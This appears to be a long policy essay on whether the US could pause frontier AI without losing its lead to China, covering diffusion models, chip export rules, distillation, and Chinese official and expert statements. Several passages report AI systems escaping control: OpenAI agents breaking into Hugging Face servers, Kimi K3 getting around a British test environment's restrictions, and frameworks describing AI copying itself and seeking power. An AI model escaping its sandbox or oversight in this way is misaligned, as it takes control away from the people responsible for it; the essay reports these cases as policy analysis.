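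Gan's second proposition covers a leader that slows down without stopping. If the leader moves at speed ν, the gap approaches (ν − a)/δ. In the example above, a leader that halves its speed to 0.5 units a month is faster than the follower's own research, so the follower never overtakes it. But the gap shrinks from 6 units towards 2.25, and with a gap of 2.25 the leader could stop for only about seven months before losing its lead. A leader that slows to 0.1 units a month is slower than the follower's own research and loses the lead after about 16 months.

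In the full calibration, the leader can stay ahead while devoting only 0.86% of its compute to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. This share is so low because the follower's own research, with equally capable AI, runs at only about 13% of the leader's full-speed pace. If Chinese labs would do better than that without an American model to follow, the minimum share needed to stay ahead would be higher.

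A country that keeps its lead can still suffer a catastrophe caused by its rival. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 29% if the leader pauses alone for a year and continues its safety research. Those figures depend on the assumption that all danger ends once either country has AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Gan also finds that some domestic safety rules lower the leader's own risk but raise global risk, because they slow the leader at a late stage, when catching up would give the follower very capable AI.

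ChinaTalk is similarly hopeful. It judges that limiting American companies' compute or their use of AI to automate research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls back less than one might expect. ChinaTalk also considers requiring companies to wait longer before releasing finished models. If Chinese labs gain about six months by following American ones, a six-month delay in releases deprives them of about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap may hardly change. Such a rule would not slow development, though, because companies would keep building stronger models internally.

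Reaching the American frontier is also different from moving beyond it, because a country that has caught up no longer has a leader to follow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Anthropic's chief executive suggests, particularly if the worry is that China would catch up and then push the frontier much further.

Premise 2 is therefore true of an indefinite halt but not a short one. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has no fixed length. Even on Gan's figures, the United States would keep its lead only if the bill's new department were ready within about a year, or sooner if China depends less on diffusion than Gan assumes.

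### Slowing down by as much as the lead

In a passage of the September essay that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If democracies slow down by more than this lead, Chinese projects that do not slow down will pull ahead. Within that limit, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on how fast AI may advance. They would use the time gained for testing and alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Some of this would need government support, because competitors face legal obstacles to coordinating their plans.

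Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports that in February 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to use export controls to keep a two-year lead over China and use part of that time to work on safety. He warned that if the two countries were level at every stage, nothing would stop either from continuing to develop AI.

Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but the present American lead is only 6 to 12 months. Diffusion may allow a longer slowdown, since a slower leader also slows the follower, but on Gan's numbers a complete stop would still have to end after a year. To get two years, the United States would probably have to widen its lead or persuade China to slow down as well. Amodei proposes attempting both.

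*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes American laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators embedded in each company, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and set safety thresholds that companies must meet before they go further. The speed limit could be a 60- to 90-day wait before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026). Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

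One 90-day wait fits easily into a lead of 6 to 12 months. Four in a row would add up to a year if all work stopped each time, but the wait applies only to work that the new model does on its successor. Human researchers could continue with older models. The delay would depend on how much of the research AI was already doing. The rule would therefore slow research most when self-improvement was fastest, which is also when it would do the most good.

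Amodei still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. Only the first concerns China. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, and suspects that he would not. If that suspicion is right, even proof that China had stopped would not persuade Amodei to support a halt.

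More ambitiously, the United States could lead a single AI project with its democratic allies. Participating companies would no longer have to race one another, and combining their chips might give them a longer lead over China. But a project of that size would be an obvious target for theft and sabotage, and it might alarm Beijing more than several competing companies do. Like Amodei, its managers could slow down alone only for as long as their lead lasted.

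### Chips, rented computers and copied answers

Amodei wants the American lead to be as large as possible. He would keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China and protect American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November he also backed three bills on chip exports, which thezvi lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

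Export controls require companies to apply for a licence before they send certain goods abroad. The American government can use them to block sales of the country's most advanced chips to Chinese buyers, who then have to train their models on fewer or weaker ones. Anthropic, in a policy paper of 2026, calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would profit from their difficulties, but Gan's model gives some support to its view. In the model, a follower approaching a leader that has stopped can advance only through its own research, and chips determine how much of that it can do. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12.

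Chinese companies have got around US export controls by smuggling chips and by renting them in other countries. A firm in Beijing can rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing anything. For years, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department advised that the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller sent the customer no goods, software or technology.

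The department changed its policy on 16 November 2026. Under its new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule also covers companies from other restricted countries, such as Russia and Iran, and access through an intermediary. Data centres that share their work count as one, so a company cannot evade the limit by spreading a training run over several buildings. Chips that are already abroad can also come under the rule if their owner begins renting them to a Chinese firm.

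The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips at full power, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak, 750 chips would take about five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek-R1. They would need more than a year to reach the 10²⁵ operations at which the Sanders–Casar bill starts to apply. A Chinese company can therefore still train a capable model on rented chips without a licence, but would struggle to keep up with the frontier that way.

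bdnews24's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train their models in Southeast Asia. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. One company under suspicion is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that rents computing power to Chinese customers, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

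Officials will consider applications under the rule case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so its effect will depend on how many they approve. WilmerHale notes that the department had earlier pressed Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked the power to act without one. American policy has also been mixed. Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, NDTV reports, although Beijing has avoided them to build up its own industry.

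Limits on distillation aim to slow the spread of AI capabilities rather than restrict compute. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which gives it some of the strong model's abilities without repeating the research behind them. Companies routinely distill their own models to produce cheaper versions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of distilling American models through thousands of fake accounts. American companies can look for such accounts and close them, and members of Congress have considered penalties for the firms behind them.

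Preventing distillation by closing accounts would only partly slow Chinese labs, because they have many other ways to follow American labs, including published papers and stolen files. Accounts used for distillation are also hard to identify, because a legitimate customer may ask as many difficult questions as a competitor does.

### How large a lead would be enough

Qian asks those who want to widen the American lead before slowing down how large a lead would be enough. Several people in Washington told Qian that tighter controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, but none could answer that question. Their policies implied that a larger lead is always better. By that standard, the United States would never be far enough ahead to slow down, and Qian fears that the advice to get ahead first will always be used to argue against any limit on speed.

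Qian argues that Americans count Chinese strengths that make little difference at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it has too few of the advanced chips needed to train models. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Americans also count the Chinese government's access to its citizens' data as an advantage, though Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, and labs in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, material. Qian concludes that none of these strengths would let China turn an American slowdown into a decisive lead.

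American companies have helped spread the fear of falling behind China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind China. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". Companies that want contracts or lighter regulation have an obvious interest in giving such warnings, so their claims about China need checking, though they may still be true.

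Qian's argument is strongest against the fear that China will overtake the United States at the frontier, and less strong against the fear that China will make better use of weaker models. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of staying one or two years behind in models while putting AI into robots, drones and weapons faster than the United States can. If that is the danger, the American lead in models compensates for slower deployment, and the United States has reason to want a larger lead than a comparison of models alone would justify.

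The best answer to Qian would be to calculate how long a lead is enough to slow down. A government could estimate how many months of safety work it needs, and slow down once the time China would take to catch up safely exceeded that. Gan's formula shows what this calculation would involve, but nobody has directly measured its main input, the share of Chinese progress that comes from diffusion. Amodei is a partial exception to Qian's rule. He wanted a two-year lead in 2025 and now supports pacing with a lead of a year at most. But he is asking for delays of only weeks or months, which is little evidence of what lead would persuade him, or Washington, to accept longer ones.

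### Whether a wider lead would put Beijing off

A country can slow down on its own, but a moratorium on both sides needs China's consent. Measures that widen the American lead may make that consent harder to get. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that China already suspects American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up. The state newspaper Global Times has complained of "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The suspicion has some basis, because the same essay that asks the world to slow down also asks the United States to keep advanced chips from China. A halt would freeze the gap that those controls had helped to create.

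In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. American officials who consider a Chinese lead intolerable should expect Chinese officials to see an American lead the same way.

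China can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and American data centres depend on many Chinese components, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV. If the American government expects retaliation, it may keep its controls weaker than it would like. Actual retaliation may leave it with little goodwill for negotiating a halt.

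Supporters of tighter controls reply that a lead improves the American position in any negotiation. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that extending the lead would give more time to manage the risks and increase American leverage. Wiblin makes the same point about stronger export controls and a possible treaty. This is plausible, because a country that expects to fall further behind has more to gain from stopping the race than one that expects to win it. A wider lead might therefore make China more interested in a halt.

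It might also make Washington less keen, for the same reason. Export controls help in bargaining only if the United States is prepared to relax them in return for something. Amodei wants to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If Washington kept the controls whatever Beijing did, signing would not improve Beijing's access to chips, and Beijing would have to want the halt for its own sake. Finke notes that the incentives of countries entering an agreement may depend sensitively on the gap between them, and here the gap gives the two governments opposite incentives.

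Controls and diplomacy have so far continued side by side. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips just as Trump was leaving to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and the two leaders reached their agreement on military AI the same month. Beijing was evidently willing to keep talking, at least about terms that did not reduce its compute.

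## What the Chinese government has said about slowing or halting AI

Chinese officials accept that people could lose control of AI, but they have rejected the slowdown that American executives proposed in September 2026. That rejection does not establish premise 3 of the objection, that the rival will not agree to stop, because the executives did not offer China a halt on equal terms. Beijing has said little publicly about whether it would accept such an offer.

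### How to weigh official Chinese sources

China's ministries, official journals and state newspapers differ a good deal in authority and address different readers. Foreigners often treat anything these sources publish as policy because the Chinese Communist Party controls them all.

Xi's speeches carry the most weight. Ministries and journals repeat his wording for months, and no official openly contradicts it. But the speeches are general. When Xi says AI must stay under human control, he commits his government to a goal but doesn't say what it would give up to reach that goal.

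The foreign ministry states the government's position to the world, usually when a spokesman answers a journalist's question. The answer shows the government's view of the proposal in the question, but little about its view of other proposals. Standards documents, which come from technical bodies under a regulator, are mostly non-binding, but they show which dangers officials take seriously enough to plan for.

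Party journals are the hardest to judge. Introvigne, in *Magnifica Humanitas and Xi Jinping's Thought on AI*, argues that a long theoretical essay in Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, is "always a signal" that the Party is setting a line for officials and academics. But Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that not all Chinese policy comes from Xi and that scholars' ideas help shape it. An essay in a Party journal may therefore announce a policy or be an attempt to influence one.

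Two signed articles from the summer of 2026 show how much such writers can differ. Both appeared on the website of Qiushi ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal. In June, Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, described AI as a tool with no consciousness or will of its own, and called the panic about machines replacing humans a "fog" that could lead to strategic misjudgment. The editors had invited Yang and two other scholars to contribute, and offered the scholars' views for readers' reference. Six weeks later, Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an article about who should take the blame if AI gets out of control, wrote that more and more people regard loss of control as a real danger rather than science fiction. Quoting only one of these articles could make the Party seem either to dismiss the risk or to fear it.

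China Daily and the Global Times publish in English for foreign readers, and their writers can be blunter than diplomats. Their articles are good evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear but not of what it would accept in a negotiation, since few governments reveal their minimum terms in advance.

### The record up to July 2026

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and proposes testing systems according to how risky they are. It also says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others from doing so. Later Chinese statements have mostly kept to these positions on human control and the equal right to develop AI. A moratorium that left one country permanently ahead would be hard to reconcile with that right.

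A year later, in September 2024, a framework written under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, explicitly described how people might lose control of AI. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework said it could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and that such AI might compete with humans for control. A few weeks earlier, Sheehan (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had observed that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

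Chinese leaders spoke about AI risk more often in 2025. At Davos in January, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang described unchecked competition between countries over AI as a "grey rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore, and said that a driver needs working brakes before pressing the accelerator. In April, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Ding's remark comes closest to the subject of a moratorium because he criticised the race itself, but he wanted safety measures so that AI development could safely go faster, and he did not suggest halting it.

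In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Its 13 points include risk assessments, common safety standards and the exchange of information about threats. Most of the others concern growth, including building data centres, supplying data and helping poorer countries use AI. The plan sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and an agreement to create it followed in July 2026. The Chinese government has promoted it mainly as a way to give developing countries a share in AI. It could in principle host talks on limiting frontier development, but it could not bind American companies unless the United States joined.

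The regulator's second framework, from September 2025, described loss of control in more detail. In its scenario, AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The framework also added "preventing loss of control" to its principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. In January 2026, the Party's main newspaper published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a staff commentator's interview with the AI scientist Zeng Yi about why the world is paying attention to superintelligence.

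In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must become better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep final authority over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the dangers, but this is a much smaller problem than the loss of control described in the frameworks. An agent deleting a customer's files would be an example. Nobody would halt frontier AI over such a failure, so the phrase "loss of control" in a Chinese document does not always indicate fear of a catastrophe.

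Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that AI should "always remain under human control", and compared it to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand li in a day, which should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) warned that pursuing speed without stability is reckless and that the reverse leads to stagnation. Its examples of risk were biased algorithms, narrow information feeds and the misuse of data, all of which a government can regulate without slowing development.

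Zhong's article appeared a week after the speech and was about the escape of OpenAI's agents, which had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong compared the agents to an exam candidate who leaves the hall to search the teacher's office for the answers. To explain why a system without malice can still be dangerous, Zhong used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips because its only goal is to make them. Zhong also cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that humans lose control completely.

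Zhong concludes that AI should be governed faster while it is being developed, and firmly rejects refusing to develop or use it. Zhong also says leading companies should proceed prudently and fit their models with guardrails, and blames the accident on the American habit of leaving AI to the market. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, which made that explanation look incomplete.

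### The replies of September 2026

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. In it, he asked American companies to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips from China, and most of the Chinese replies focused on the second request. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. The Global Times relayed the remark, so it is slightly weaker evidence than a statement from the ministry itself. Stan notes that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal post as though it were White House policy.

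On Monday, China Daily's editors dismissed calls by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for a slower pace as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. They argued that chip controls had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, so the Americans were now trying to restrict software as well. They compared the three companies' plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". This is a complaint about being left out, and inviting China to help negotiate the rules would answer much of it. The editors ended by recommending that the two countries cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

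The Global Times went further in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), where Chinese experts claimed that American executives who want to slow down and politicians who refuse to do so share the aim of containing China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would keep its word: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma's comment is a Chinese version of premise 4. The fear that others will keep running prevents cooperation in an assurance game, but proof that American companies had stopped could, in principle, relieve it.

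Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun made two statements, and many accounts quote only the first. On Monday he said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. On Tuesday he was much less dismissive of the danger of AI. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes him calling on countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could find a solution alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role.

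Guo's two statements are compatible, because on Monday he objected to how American executives were using the danger, and on Tuesday he agreed that the danger exists. He did not say on either day whether China would slow down if the United States did. He said that Beijing gives equal emphasis to development and security, which rules out neglecting either but does not rule out a temporary stop.

On the same Monday, China released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which an official standards body had drafted under the regulator's guidance. The framework says AI is showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", which Amodei had also named as a reason to slow down. It calls for attention and vigilance to the possibility that AI's evolution "may exceed human anticipation and control". The 2024 version discussed what future AI might do and the 2025 version discussed a sudden leap, while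 version 3.0 describes a process already under way.

They drew a milder conclusion from it than Amodei did, since vigilance does not require a company to stop and the framework offers recommendations rather than legal limits. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, nevertheless sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume, as quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The two agree on several dangers but disagree about how to respond and who should be ahead in the meantime.

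### What the security minister fears

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence and secret police agency. His essay on AI appeared in the internet regulator's magazine on 13 September, only a day after Amodei's. He may well have written it before Amodei's was published, and Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that he had coordinated the timing. His failure to mention the American proposals is therefore not an implicit response to them.

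Chen put the threat to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" first among six main risks, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He was referring to hostile forces that use AI to fabricate rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the New York Times the example of a fake video in which Xi appears to make an announcement (Digi24, *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*).

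Chen also warned that foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect state secrets, and that AI makes it much easier to find and exploit flaws in software. He said two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, pose a serious risk to China's infrastructure, but did not accuse anyone of using them against it. Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر* points out that he did not discuss AI's existential risks or any need to slow it down. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) makes a similar observation and concludes that Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart than about AI killing everyone.

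A halt would limit these threats, because American models that find weaknesses in Chinese networks would stop improving, as would the tools for making fake videos. But Chen sought safety in advancing China's own technology. He called AI the main arena of technological competition and a new front in the rivalry between great powers. He thought the recent war between the United States and Iran had shown that the more technologically advanced side has the advantage in battle, so he wanted China to become self-sufficient in key technologies, including the advanced chips used to train models. At home he wanted tighter Party control over AI and, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), a comprehensive risk-prevention system set up quickly.

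Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reads the essay as a red line set before the two governments' talks. In his view, Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with an adversary and will never give up political security or control of its data for an international agreement. This is a reasonable account of the security ministry's priorities, but it does not show that a halt would violate them. The Party's hold on power does not depend on training a larger model next year, and a model that escaped human control would threaten the Party too. Inspection is harder to reconcile with those priorities, because a verified halt would probably require foreigners to examine Chinese data centres, or at least require equipment that reports on them, and Chen's ministry exists partly to keep foreigners from learning such things.

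### The Qiushi article on an "intelligence explosion"

The strongest warning came on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that an article in Qiushi warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. In English, the phrase usually means that AI systems improve themselves faster and faster until they far surpass people. The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, is less precise, and some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst". On that reading, the term may refer to a rapid spread of new abilities without runaway self-improvement, though the warning about human survival is equally serious.

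The article did not call for slower development. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, but jacquesthibs notes that others may regard the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

Sheehan's claim rests on where the warning appeared as much as on what it said. The commentary on the regulator's website had already mentioned threats to human survival, and Zhong had retold the paperclip story on Qiushi's site in July. But a website runs many articles, whereas Party officials read the journal itself to learn which ideas to take seriously. An editor who prints a warning of extinction there, days before a summit, presumably expects no objection from superiors. Its publication therefore amounts to permission to discuss the danger, which is well short of an instruction to act on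 it.

Ten days later, People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) welcomed AI as a new source of growth, citing robotic arms in factories and driverless trucks in mines. The Party's main newspaper would probably have sounded more cautious if the Qiushi article had announced a change in policy. The leadership most likely holds both views, much as the American government funds AI safety research while promising to win the AI race.

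### Whether Beijing has refused a mutual halt

Since 2024, official Chinese texts have acknowledged in increasingly definite language that humans could lose control of AI, and both Xi and the foreign ministry have publicly endorsed the need to prevent it. The texts do not reveal how likely Chinese leaders think this is. In the worked example earlier, a government preferred a joint halt to racing alone only if it put the chance that one racer would cause a catastrophe above 40%. An official who "cannot rule out" a catastrophe might put the chance at 1%. These documents therefore show that Beijing has a reason to consider a halt, but not that the reason is strong enough for it to prefer one.

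Beijing has plainly rejected a slowdown on American terms. Those terms were poor for China because Amodei wanted to widen the American lead and keep the chip controls while everyone slowed down. Even a Chinese leader terrified of superintelligence would have had good reason to decline, so the refusal is weak evidence of how he would respond to a better offer.

No American president has publicly proposed a mutual, verified halt to China, and Chinese officials have not publicly ruled one out. The two governments may have discussed one in private. The angry replies from Guo and the state newspapers in September were to a different proposal, although supporters of the objection often treat them as China's answer to a mutual halt.

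There is still a serious case that China would refuse any halt. Its leaders have tied their economic plans to AI. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the AI Plus initiative as a national strategy for spreading AI throughout the economy, government, research and daily life. The latest Five-Year Plan makes AI adoption one of its main strategies, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing will not put at risk after years of catching up. Su was discussing a pause designed by American firms, but his reasoning would apply to other pauses. Yang has doubts about thinking machines but wants China to lead rather than follow, which would be impossible during a halt.

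Beijing could also have proposed a halt itself when it launched global AI initiatives in 2023 and 2025, or when it created an international organisation in 2026. It did not, which may suggest that it does not badly want everyone to stop.

Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. AI Plus is mainly about using AI, and a moratorium on frontier development would let Chinese factories and hospitals keep the models they have and find new uses for them. Zhong's refusal to give up AI is also compatible with a limit on the most capable new models. A country that is behind has a tactical reason not to propose a freeze, since it would look as if it were admitting that it cannot catch up. China also has something to gain from stopping, because it has far less compute than the United States and might expect to lose a race that depends increasingly on compute.

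On balance, the claim in premise 3 that China will not agree goes beyond the evidence. China would very probably refuse a halt that left American chip controls in place and let Washington judge compliance. Its response to an equal halt with credible inspection is unknown. Many supporters of a moratorium draw a more hopeful conclusion from the Qiushi article, but China could refuse those terms too.

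A formal American offer would be the clearest test of Beijing's position. Washington could propose that both countries stop training AI models above a given amount of compute, accept the same inspections and discuss relaxing chip controls. Rejecting the offer whatever the terms would suggest that Beijing opposes any halt, while bargaining over the threshold, the inspectors and the chips would suggest that it mainly objects to American dominance. The offer would have to be credible, though, and Chinese officials could reasonably doubt one from Trump, who has rejected international AI regulation.

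Smaller tests of China's willingness to accept a verified halt would not need a treaty. The two governments could ask their engineers to work out how each might check a data centre without learning what its owner had trained there, and neither would have to commit to a halt. If China refused even to study the problem, that would support the view that it would reject any verified halt, although its security ministry might refuse for other reasons.

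The foreign ministry official Sun Xiaobo told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. If the eventual law, or a fourth version of the framework, required Chinese companies to stop training a model once it showed certain dangerous abilities, Beijing would have accepted that stopping is sometimes the right response, and it would be harder to argue that a mutual halt contradicts its basic principles. A law that required only registration and testing would be less encouraging but hardly decisive, since China might save an offer to stop for a negotiation in which it could get something in return.

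China has reversed this kind of position before, on nuclear testing, but it took 33 years. In 1963 Beijing denounced the treaty that banned most nuclear tests as a fraud designed to protect the great powers' monopoly. Chinese newspapers now say much the same about pacing AI development. China tested its first bomb the following year, in 1964. In 1996, after 45 tests, it stopped and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. But it agreed to stop only after it had built the weapons it wanted, and a moratorium on frontier AI would require it to stop while it was still behind.

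## What Chinese scientists and companies say and do

Chinese scientists and executives have spoken more freely than their government about whether frontier AI development should slow down. Most of those who commented publicly in late 2026 opposed a slowdown, although some want firm limits on particular kinds of AI. The leading Chinese companies say they have much the same goal as American ones, but the state focuses mostly on using AI throughout the economy. Premise 1 of the objection, that being first is worth a great deal to each government, may therefore be truer of the US government than of China's.

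### The Hong Kong forum

On 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays on slowing AI development, several Chinese experts rejected the idea at a forum in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held the forum with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

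"Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. The Free Press Journal reports that he told regulators not to curb progress over any single worry. But he made an exception for AI that might exceed the bounds its designers set or change its goals by itself, which he thought regulators should restrict.

Gao's exception covers much of what supporters of a halt fear, but such a system is difficult to recognise before someone has built it. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, enforcing Gao's exception would mean stopping some harmless training runs too, as would enforcing a ban on superintelligence. Neither man drew that conclusion. Xue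 thinks that recursive self-improvement has already begun in the industry, but according to DonanımHaber he would rather monitor models' behaviour closely than slow their development.

Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with constant innovation. He described AI as an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and wanted developers to be required to report incidents. He also thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests.

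The comparison with aviation is a weaker argument against a halt than Gong's conclusion suggests. Aviation regulators sometimes order halts too. In March 2019, after two crashes, China was the first country to ground Boeing's 737 MAX. But aviation became safe largely because investigators learned from crashes, and supporters of a halt fear an AI accident so large that nobody could learn from it. Incident reports would help if small failures come before big ones, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July suggests they sometimes do. Market forces are a less promising guide, because the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" complained that competition stops any one company from slowing down.

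### Eric Xu's advice to speed up

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, had gone further in September than the Hong Kong speakers. Five days after Amodei's first essay, he told reporters that Chinese developers should perhaps "speed up their pace" until they too could sense the dangers, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He reasoned that American companies have far more computing power and so may see dangers in their models that Chinese companies cannot yet see in theirs. He added that developing AI has to be balanced against managing its risks. Huawei later published the exchange itself, as 凤凰网's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) reports, so the remarks were evidently not careless.

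Xu's objection differs from the one in the state newspapers. Hall, Pan and Baptista describe Chinese researchers and state media arguing that a slowdown would preserve the American lead (*L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*). Xu, however, accepted that the Americans might be sincere, and even right.

Some engineers at Chinese labs told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat seems distant when their own models still trail American ones, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). In the same article, Zilan Qian agreed that American labs may see more dangerous things because they are further ahead. She added that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating what their work does to society.

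If Xu is right, part of the disagreement should disappear without any diplomacy. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so by about April 2027 they should be showing the behaviour that alarmed American labs in September 2026. But Chinese labs will notice it only if they test for it, and Qian's remark gives some reason to doubt that they will. Chinese models may already have reached this point. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British test environment a month before Xu spoke.

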